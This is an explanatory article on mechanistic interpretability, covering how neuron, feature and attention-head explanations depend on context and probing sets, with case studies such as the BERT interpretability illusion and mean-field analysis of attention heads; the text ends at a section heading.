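# Interpreting Model Components Whose Behavior Depends on Context

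## What it means for a component to depend on context

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals. In a language model, which is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, a "component" can be anything from a single neuron to a group of parts that carry out a task together. Explanations of components are usually short, such as "this neuron detects French", "that direction represents honesty", or "these parts copy a name from earlier in the sentence".

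Researchers find such explanations by running the model on a chosen set of inputs, the probing set, and observing or altering the component as it runs. In use, the model receives other inputs, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions that a company puts before every user's message), a fifty-turn conversation or a whole contract. Context is everything in the input besides the piece a researcher is probing. If the inputs in use differ in kind from the probing set, which is called a distribution shift, an explanation that fit every example the researchers examined may no longer fit. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both settings. When an explanation fails, researchers therefore have to ask whether the component behaved differently at all, since the explanation may have been wrong from the start, and if it did, how the same weights produced different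 behavior.

### How earlier text reaches a component

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that most later interpretability papers start from. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which begins as the token's own vector. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

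Each layer has a feed-forward half and an attention half. The feed-forward half consists of neurons and processes each position separately, so a neuron at the word "bank" can use information about other words only if the residual stream at "bank" already contains it. The attention half brings in information from other words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as reading from the residual streams at the current and previous positions, gathering information from some of them and writing it into the current one. How much each position contributes depends on a comparison between its vector and the current vector, so the contributions also change with the text. A mask blocks later tokens, so information flows only forward.

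The system prompt comes first, so every later position can receive information from it. If the sentence "The bank raised its rates" appears under two different system prompts, the token "bank" enters the model with the same vector in both cases, apart from any position encoding. After one attention layer the two vectors can already differ, and some layers later the residual stream at "bank" may carry traces of an instruction to answer as a pirate or to distrust financial news. A neuron at that layer applies the same weights to different inputs in the two cases.

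In this weak sense, almost every component past the first layer depends on context, and the model would be useless otherwise. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns little more than which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Dependence on context becomes a problem when it makes a description of the component inaccurate.

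### How researchers explain a component

A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The most common way to explain a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what these top-activating examples have in common. Often a second language model examines the examples and writes a label for the neuron.

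But single neurons tend to activate on several unrelated things, so researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a separate network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b. The f's come from a large learned dictionary, b is a constant, and training pushes most of the a's to zero. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that a typical dictionary has 16 to 128 times as many items as x has numbers. Each item is a feature, and researchers label it much as they label a neuron.

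Researchers can also start from a concept and look for it in the model. They collect labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. A linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space along which the concept appears to vary. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

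To find out what a component does, researchers have to intervene on it as well as observe it. Ablation removes the component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average, and the change in the model's output measures what the component was contributing. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the one it had on another input. For example, a researcher can copy an activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and check whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, x + αv, to change what the model does.

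Experiments of this kind can identify a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the model's parts and connections that is responsible for a particular behavior. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behavior it still reproduces.

Each of these results has been shown only for the inputs that produced it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a dataset doesn't elicit a behavior, the components behind it stay inactive and a search by activation will miss them. Intervention results also depend on the inputs. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), patching results depend on which prompts supply and receive the activation, on the contrast between them and on the measure of success. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines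 patching, ablation and steering as tests of whether a variable matters for a behavior "on a specified distribution".

### A unit that flips its sign

Suppose a unit in a model outputs w × c, where w is 1 when a certain word is present and 0 when it is absent. The value of c is +1 in every prompt of the probing set and −1 in any prompt that carries a certain instruction, such as to treat whatever the user quotes as false. A researcher who never tried that instruction will report that the unit detects the word and has an effect of +1, and every test will support that conclusion. The top-activating examples all contain the word, a probe on the unit's output reaches an AUROC of 1, and ablating the unit removes a contribution of exactly 1 whenever the word is present.

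If 30% of the prompts in actual use carry the instruction, the average effect over prompts that contain the word is 0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The effect is as strong as before on every one of these prompts, but its sign is reversed on 30% of them, so someone who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that the effect had weakened. As a detector of the word, the unit's output now has an AUROC of 0.7 overall. On just the prompts with the instruction, the AUROC is 0, because the output still perfectly separates prompts that contain the word from those that don't, but in reverse order.

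Suppose a unit has an effect of −1 on a share p of the prompts containing a given word, and +1 on the rest. Its average effect is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 the average is zero, so a researcher who looked only at average ablation effects would dismiss the unit even though it affects every one of these prompts. The standard deviation shows the variation that the average hides. At p = 0.3 the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.92, whereas a unit with a steady effect of 0.4 would have the same average but a standard deviation of zero.

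Neurons in real models multiply like this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, study the gated neurons found in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, which take two readings of the residual stream. Each neuron passes one reading through a function that stays near zero for negative values and grows with positive ones, then multiplies the result by the other reading. When the first reading is strongly positive, the sign of the second determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. One of the types they define comes very close to w × c. In their illustration, one reading detects "review" as a likely next word and the other detects whether a verb is due. The neuron makes "review" more likely if a verb is due and less likely if not. Their classification uses only the weights, so it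 shows that a neuron can flip in this way but not how often changing the system prompt makes one flip.

Averages hide reversals in measured data too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested several ways of constructing a steering direction, and each moved the model toward the intended answer on average. But the model moved the opposite way on between 29% and 43% of individual samples, and on about half of the samples in the six datasets where steering worked worst.

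### Where an explanation can go wrong

A label such as "detects the word, effect +1" describes both what activates the component and what the component then does to the output, and either description can be wrong while the other is right.

A component may activate on different things in different contexts. A feature that activates on insults in chat messages might not activate on insults in a legal transcript, or might activate on something else there. A monitor that relies on the feature's activation then misses insults or raises false alarms.

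A component may also activate exactly as before while its downstream effect changes. Its contribution is one term in a sum, and later layers may cancel that term, leave it unused, or multiply it by something that the system prompt has altered. Top-activating examples cannot reveal this, because they contain no information about effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and, when amplified, promotes talk of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The paper reports that, across several models, labels written from activating examples were better at predicting what triggers a feature than labels written from its effects on the output, but generally worse at predicting what it does to the text.

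*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 features of a small Gemma model that had well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. For 70.7% of the features, the two descriptions named different concepts. The two concepts were usually related. For example, a feature active on tourism promoted Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. A few pairs had no visible connection, such as a feature active on the word "progress" that promoted British forms like "whilst". These results don't show that a feature's effects vary with context, but a researcher who had checked only what activates a feature would have no way of noticing if they did.

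The remaining possibility is that the component did not change, and the stated explanation and a rival both fit the probing set. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes a feature that matches the label "honesty" on a set of examples where the honest texts are also the formal ones, so "formality" fits just as well. If the feature tracked formality all along, the honesty label will fail on the first casual, honest message, even though the feature still behaves as it did before. Probes have the same problem when two labels agree on every example in the probing set.

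These failures can occur together, as with the w × c unit. If the component under study is the unit itself, the instruction changes its activation from +1 to −1. If the component is an earlier neuron that supplies w, its activation on the word stays the same and only its effect is reversed. In both cases, c was +1 throughout the probing set, so probing on it could not distinguish an effect equal to w from one equal to w × c.

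A wrong label is worth distinguishing from a real dependence on context because the remedies differ. A feature that tracks formality needs a new label. A component that behaves differently under different system prompts needs a label that includes the condition, which somebody has to find. Strictly speaking, every failure could be described as a probing set that failed to reveal the true rule, since the weights are frozen and some longer rule that includes the context was true from the beginning.

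### Association, intervention, counterfactual

How broadly an explanation applies also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks causal questions on three rungs. They illustrate it with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

The weakest claim is association. Suppose that activations at one layer differ between the prompts a model refuses and the prompts it answers. A probe can then predict refusal from those activations, and the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. But the model may not use this information, because something else in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal.

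The researcher then replaces the activations, and the refusal rate changes. This supports the claim that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms in the model may also produce refusals, and the result may not hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

A counterfactual question concerns a single run of the model, so even a sound answer doesn't establish what the model would do on other prompts. For example, if the model went along with a particular harmful prompt, would it have refused had one activation been different? Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run what background conditions produced it, change the one variable, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second of these steps. Because a transformer's pass over a prompt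 is a fixed calculation, rerunning the prompt with one activation replaced does answer the question for that exact replacement. But the counterfactuals that matter for safety tend to be about meanings, such as what would have happened had the model not taken the request for fiction, and answering those requires an account of which other activations would also have changed.

Evidence that a direction detects a concept cannot replace evidence about what adding that direction does to the model's output. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents directions along which texts with a concept score higher than texts without it. Adding more of such a direction reduces the concept in the output, although a researcher with only the probe's score would have predicted an increase.

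Papers still often word their findings too strongly. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, under human supervision, grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. Allowing conventional phrases like "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%. They note that this measures wording, not whether the findings are correct.

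Moving up the ladder of causation does not by itself widen the range of inputs tested. Ablating the w × c unit on a thousand prompts that contain the word but lack the instruction is a sound causal experiment, but it gives +1 every time. Whether an effect measured in one population holds in another is a separate problem, known in causal inference as transportability. Solving it requires knowing how the two populations differ, which for this unit includes whether the instruction is present.

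## A BERT neuron that seemed to mean three different things

An early and still much-cited case of a label that depended on the probing set comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence in both directions at once and produces a vector for each token, rather than continuing a text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single neurons in its final layer had meanings a person could recognize. A pilot on one dataset suggested that many did, but many of those meanings disappeared on another dataset.

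For the full experiment, they ran 624,712 sentences through the standard model, with no further training. The sentences came from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering benchmark, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the final-layer output at a special token that BERT users commonly treat as a summary of the sentence. A "neuron" in this paper is one of those 768 numbers. This differs from a neuron inside a feed-forward layer, which matters when comparing the result with later work.

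The team sorted each collection by a neuron's activation and read the top ten sentences. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from the question-answering passages began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In those from the novels, characters took things out of bags and pockets: a document from a briefcase, a business card, a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

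To find out how common this was, annotators examined sets of ten sentences and marked any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the ten whose vectors x had the largest dot product ⟨x, v⟩ with a random direction v, and the rest contained random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

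| What selected the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four collections, a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns, after the team merged descriptions that meant the same thing.

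The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 91% for neurons and 5% to 31% for random sentences, so small samples don't explain that gap, though they could hide a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The random directions are still the most damaging part of the result, because nobody has reason to think that a random direction has a function in BERT, yet annotators found patterns along them about as often as along neurons. A pattern in the top ten sentences was therefore very weak evidence that a neuron had a function. BERT's weights were the same throughout, so each label for neuron 221 described the collection of sentences at least as much as the neuron.

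### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the datasets, the geometry of BERT's vector space and the annotators. The four datasets occupy separate regions of that space, and a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average.

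A map analogy shows how the regions and the clusters combine. The northernmost towns of Italy lie in Alpine valleys, those of Australia on a tropical coast, and those of Chile in a desert. Someone who knew only one of these countries might conclude that "north" means mountains, tropics, or desert, depending on the country. The northernmost towns in each country resemble one another because neighboring places usually do, and the towns farthest in another direction would also have something in common.

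The paper distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept, and the map illustrates each. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, just as June days get longer toward the north in all three countries. A dataset-level concept follows a direction only within one region, just as going north brings colder weather in Italy but not in Australia. A local concept, like desert, forms clusters, and no single direction consistently leads to more of it.

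If annotators had mostly been recognizing local clusters, the top sentences for a "meaningful" direction should be about as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbors. The team made one histogram of the similarities between top sentences and their nearest neighbors in the full space, and another of the similarities among the top sentences. They measured the overlap as L(h₁, h₂) = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)), which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms that don't overlap. L averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for directions where they had not (p = 0.0004). The team concludes that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. The difference is good evidence that clusters play a part, but both averages are so close to zero that "primarily" seems too strong.

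Odd sentences were another possible cause of the illusion, but it persisted when the team left out the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences, and even when they left out 10%. That 1% had filled 48% of all the places in the top tens, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric had appeared in the lists of 56 neurons.

Some directions did carry over between collections. For each neuron, the researchers divided a collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% for random orderings. The share that changed steadily in every collection compared was 7% to 11% for any two collections, 3% to 4% for any three, and 1.9% for all four. About 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four,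 compared with about 0.06% expected if the collections were unrelated, so BERT does have global directions. The tokens that most often changed steadily were words like "can", "is", "was" and "she", which are much less specific than song titles. Between the novels and the question-answering passages, 7.4% of pairs changed steadily in both, but only 5.9% did so in the same direction. In the other 1.5% or so, a token became more common along the neuron in one collection and rarer in the other.

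### How researchers score a description

Language models now write and grade most descriptions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) explain in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the grading model uses a description to predict activations on new text. The score may be the correlation between predicted and real activations, or the accuracy with which the grading model picks out the passages that activate the component. Grading guards well against imagined patterns, because a description of a pattern that isn't there won't predict activations. It is much less effective against a narrow choice of text, since the test passages often come from the same collection as the examples.

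A description can also be far too broad and still score well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, labeled as web development instructions. When a model wrote texts from this label, none of them activated the feature. The feature responds to code in the programming language Dart, particularly items such as "package:flutter". The label could easily have scored well in a test that mixed Dart passages with random text, because Dart code looks like web development and random text mostly doesn't. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

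Strong activations are also a poor guide to weak ones, and a description of only the neuron's most prominent meaning misses the others. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activating passages into groups by meaning, then revises each group's description against measured activations. The revised descriptions correlate better with the neuron's behavior than descriptions written in a single pass.

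Sorting examples doesn't help when nothing in the probing set activates the neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) avoids this problem by working mostly from the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It uses one sample text for calibration and approximates what several attention heads with broad, stable attention pass to the first layer's neurons. The method found neurons that respond to the character of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English and some that never activated on the sample text.

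### Features that stay silent on similar text

Tian and colleagues measured a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates on text similar to its activating examples. They left descriptions out of the test because a failure could otherwise come from the description rather than the feature. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same properties. They scored sensitivity as the fraction of the new snippets on which the feature activates.

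In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most features did well. But among the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

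Larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It also declined with size in a separate collection of smaller dictionaries, which covered seven types of sparse autoencoder. One known cause of missed activations is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. Absorption may be more common in larger dictionaries because they have more of these specific features.

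These averages probably make the features look better than they are. The method excludes rare features and those that often stop activating when the experimenters cut their examples to ten tokens on either side. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The second filter is most likely to remove features that need a long context, so the study leaves out many of the features whose labels are most at risk when the context changes.

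### Single neurons in late 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata counts "poles", meaning the positive or negative side of one neuron's activation. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of what looks like a jumble is a neuron extending its job to related inputs, as when a detector of "iy" extends to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

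Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation must be before an auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to put less weight on those weak activations. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, and most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. From a written description, a judge model could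 tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. A model could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Passing this last test is meaningful, since the Dart feature's label failed a basic version of it, but the test can't reveal triggers that the description leaves out.

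*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation measurement on 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model must keep to stay within the same loss falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialization in those models therefore comes from the selection of inputs, as it did for BERT's random directions. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate or run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

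### The sign and the context

A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these contributions into words. A single contribution expressed two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

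A researcher who probed this neuron on security forums and then on religious texts would get two incompatible labels, just as with neuron 221. Here the conflict disappears once the label also describes the neuron's output. Neuron 221 probably has no similar solution. The BERT study looked only at activations, and its neurons were coordinates of a sum to which many components contribute. Feed-forward neurons are more likely to have individual meanings, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The 2026 results therefore don't overturn the 2021 result, but they cast doubt on its method of interpreting neurons from activations alone, because the automated description of when the John neuron activates doesn't mention John.

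The sign of that neuron's activation also matters. The neuron writes "John" when its activation is negative, so a list of the passages with the highest activations would miss the passages where it does this. Even a neuron with one clear meaning for each sign needs two labels, and the text determines which one applies, as in the gated neurons that Gerstner and Schütze classified.

A vector's effect on the output may also depend on context. Even if we find only one concept at a time, later layers may use the same vector differently at different times. The translation tool, the J-lens, is not well suited to detecting this. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, it averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, so it gives a vector's usual meaning and could miss an exception confined to one kind of prompt.

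Some evidence suggests that neuron labels are useful on new material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their activating passages, descriptions and outputs, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

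How reassuring this is depends on which prompts matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability was originally meant, in part, to anticipate behavior in unexpected situations, for which typical text may be a poor guide. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The label "Colorado" would be nearly complete on general web text, but in an archive of storm reports, the ten passages that activate the neuron most might all be about tornadoes.

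## Attention heads that do different jobs in different texts

Neurons get their information about other words from attention heads, which move it between positions. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write what a head adds to the residual stream at position j as

z_j = Σ p_j(i) · v(x_i), summed over all positions i up to and including j.

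Here x_i is the head's input vector at position i, and v is a fixed function that maps x_i to a "value" vector. The weight p_j(i) is the share of position j's attention that goes to position i. These weights sum to 1 over i, so the head's output at position j is a weighted average of value vectors.

Context affects both the shares and the values in this formula. A new word can draw attention away from the others, which changes the shares, and the values depend on the information each x_i has already picked up from the surrounding text. For example, a head that always attends to the surname in a sentence may pick up information about a murder trial from "Smith" in one article and about a tennis final in another, even though its attention is identical in both.

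### Heads with several jobs

Interpretability researchers have often named heads after a single job. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper's test uses no surrounding text. It runs a token such as "Monday" through the model's first feed-forward layer and the head's output weights, then checks whether the result favors "Tuesday" over every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months and letters.

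Testing a head only on isolated sequence tokens can't reveal its other jobs. To look for them, researchers ran the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 (layer 12, head 0), on 128 random passages from a large mixed collection of text. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and examined the cases where prediction got worse. Succession, the job the head is named for, accounted for only 38.2% of the head's reduction in prediction loss. The head also completed acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copied earlier tokens, and raised the probability of items more than one step ahead in a sequence. Another 28.7% of the reduction came from cases that fit none of these descriptions.

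In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of each layer's heads in GPT-2 Small. For each of the model's 144 heads, they examined the ten features most attributable to it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. They confirmed one case by ablation. Head 10.2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. Removing it did more damage on both tasks than removing any other head in its layer. One confirmed case is weak support for the 90% estimate, and the team acknowledges that a small sample of features can hide a common pattern.

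Some heads do one job, but only under a certain condition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so after "Ada Lovelace … Ada" it promotes "Lovelace". GPT-2 Small has two such heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues measured how much attention each gave to the token that induction would copy. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 even when only one token matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 in that case, but more than 0.7 when the match was longer. On real text with longer matches, the researchers changed one earlier token so that only one token still matched. This cut head 5.1's score from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Someone who tested only single-token matches could conclude that head 5.1 hardly does induction.

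In November 2026, Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reported a count for a larger model, Mistral-7B. Using text from four novels, Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve operations according to where it landed, such as on the previous token or on an earlier copy of the current one. He excluded "sinks", tokens that absorb a head's attention when the head has nothing to contribute, which took 60% of the total. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the main operation received only 23% of the remaining attention.

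A head could do one job by reading from many distances, so this doesn't show that 1,005 heads have several jobs. The count also depends on the categories. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads that serve several languages and several kinds of relation between words, and suggests that their outputs share some component. A head that seems to do two jobs may therefore be doing one job that needs a broader description.

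### Heads that activate a neuron only in some phrases

A neuron can keep the same label in two contexts while different heads activate it. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied next-token neurons, whose output promotes one particular word. For each neuron they selected in GPT-2 Large, they found the 20 prompts that activated it most. They took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how strongly the head contributes to the neuron's activation. They kept the heads that contributed to it on between a quarter and three quarters of the prompts.

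One head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" receives input from one head in "peaked at number one" and from another in "passport number". A researcher who ablated the "peaked at number one" head only on prompts about music charts would overestimate how much the "number" neuron depends on it.

Most of the heads were harder to describe. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active and used it to classify new prompts, with an average score of about 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Ablation did support the general pattern, since removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's word more on prompts where the head was active than where it wasn't. But the drops were small, perhaps because other heads have the same effect. Neo and colleagues looked only at prompts that activate a neuron very strongly,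 so the same heads may behave differently when the activation is weaker.

### Predicting a head from its averages

The studies above depended on a person recognizing a head's job. Adler and colleagues instead ask how much of a head's output could be predicted from an average.

They run the model on about two million tokens of web text. For each head and each pair of token types (a type is a vocabulary entry, such as "October"), they record W_st, the average attention that a token of type s gives to each available occurrence of type t. They also record μ_t, the average value vector of type t. For a new text in which type t occurs n_t times, they predict the attention on t as

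Â_t = n_t W_st / Σ_u n_u W_su,

and the head's contribution as ẑ = Σ_t Â_t μ_t. The paper calls this a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many separate interactions with their average. The prediction ignores word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves it unchanged.

The remainder, z − ẑ, is the context-specific part. The researchers measure it as D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ), which is 0 if the real and predicted vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if opposite. The cosine ignores length, so a head whose output merely doubled would score 0.

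The remainder splits exactly into two sums:

z − ẑ = Σ_t (A_t − Â_t) v̄_t + Σ_t Â_t (v̄_t − μ_t).

A_t is the attention that type t actually receives, and v̄_t is the attention-weighted average of its values in this text. The first sum comes from unusual attention and the second from contextualized values. Suppose a head at the word "was" normally gives 0.3 to "October" and 0.1 to "cold", and a text contains one of each and nothing else the head can attend to. The predicted shares of attention are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the head gives 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the first sum is half the difference between the two values. If the attention is as predicted but the value for "October" reflects that the text is about the Russian Revolution, only the second sum is nonzero.

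In GPT-2, the average deviation was 0.46 on random tokens with a repeated stretch, which require induction. It was 0.37 on few-shot prompts, which give worked examples ("hot:cold") before a new question, and 0.29 on web text. Unusual attention made up most of the deviation in each case, though contextualized values made up a larger share on few-shot prompts than on random tokens with a repeated stretch.

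Random tokens without any repetition also scored 0.29. Shuffling web text raised the model's prediction loss by 2.53 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), but shuffling these random tokens made almost no difference. The random sequences contained no useful context, and they deviated mainly because they were unlike the text used to compute the averages. A head may therefore deviate on an unusual prompt without doing anything useful with it.

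### When heads begin to depend on context

To find out when context starts to matter, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They tested 19 copies of each of three models, which have 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. In every copy, they replaced the output of every head with its mean-field prediction wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common types. These types account for 65% of positions.

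For about the first hundred training steps, the replacement hardly worsened the models' predictions, although their loss had already fallen by more than three nats by then. Their heads were still dividing attention mostly by how often each type occurred. The replacement began to do more damage around step 128 in all three models, and the damage grew steeply from steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones when intact, but all three did about equally well with the averages in place, so the advantage of size came mostly from processing that depends on context.

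The result held when the replacement covered 80% of positions. The drop in performance from replacing heads late in training may still overstate how much individual heads depend on context, because replacing all of them at once gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

### What a ranking by deviation finds and misses

Adler and colleagues also ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how far each head's output deviates from its average over all contexts with the same current token type. The top twenty include three induction heads and five "name movers", which copy names from earlier in a sentence. Five others, all in early layers, write information about position, so their output on a given word changes as a document gets longer.

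A high rank shows that context affects a head's behavior, but not what the head computes. To learn that, the researchers had to read the passages with the largest deviations and translate the remainders into words with the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. For head L9H8, the remainder matched the document's topic in all eight passages they examined. In an article about a baseball player, for example, it translated to "Padres" and "MLB". Head L6H2 ranks fourth, but they could not work out what it does.

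Low-ranking heads can still be important. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, rank near the bottom because an average by token type captures this rule almost perfectly. One of them, L0H1, scores 0.001. Several previous-token heads also rank low because the averages' errors, though large in any single text, cancel over many texts. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads to record which token came before each token, and name movers rely on duplicate-token heads, so circuits combine heads from both ends of the ranking.

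The kind of text matters too. Gemma 2 2B's strongest induction head ranks third of 208 by this score, but 203rd when the researchers average its deviation over individual passages of web text. Web text rarely contains the repetition that triggers the head, so on most passages the head behaves as the averages predict.

### Vectors that carry a task

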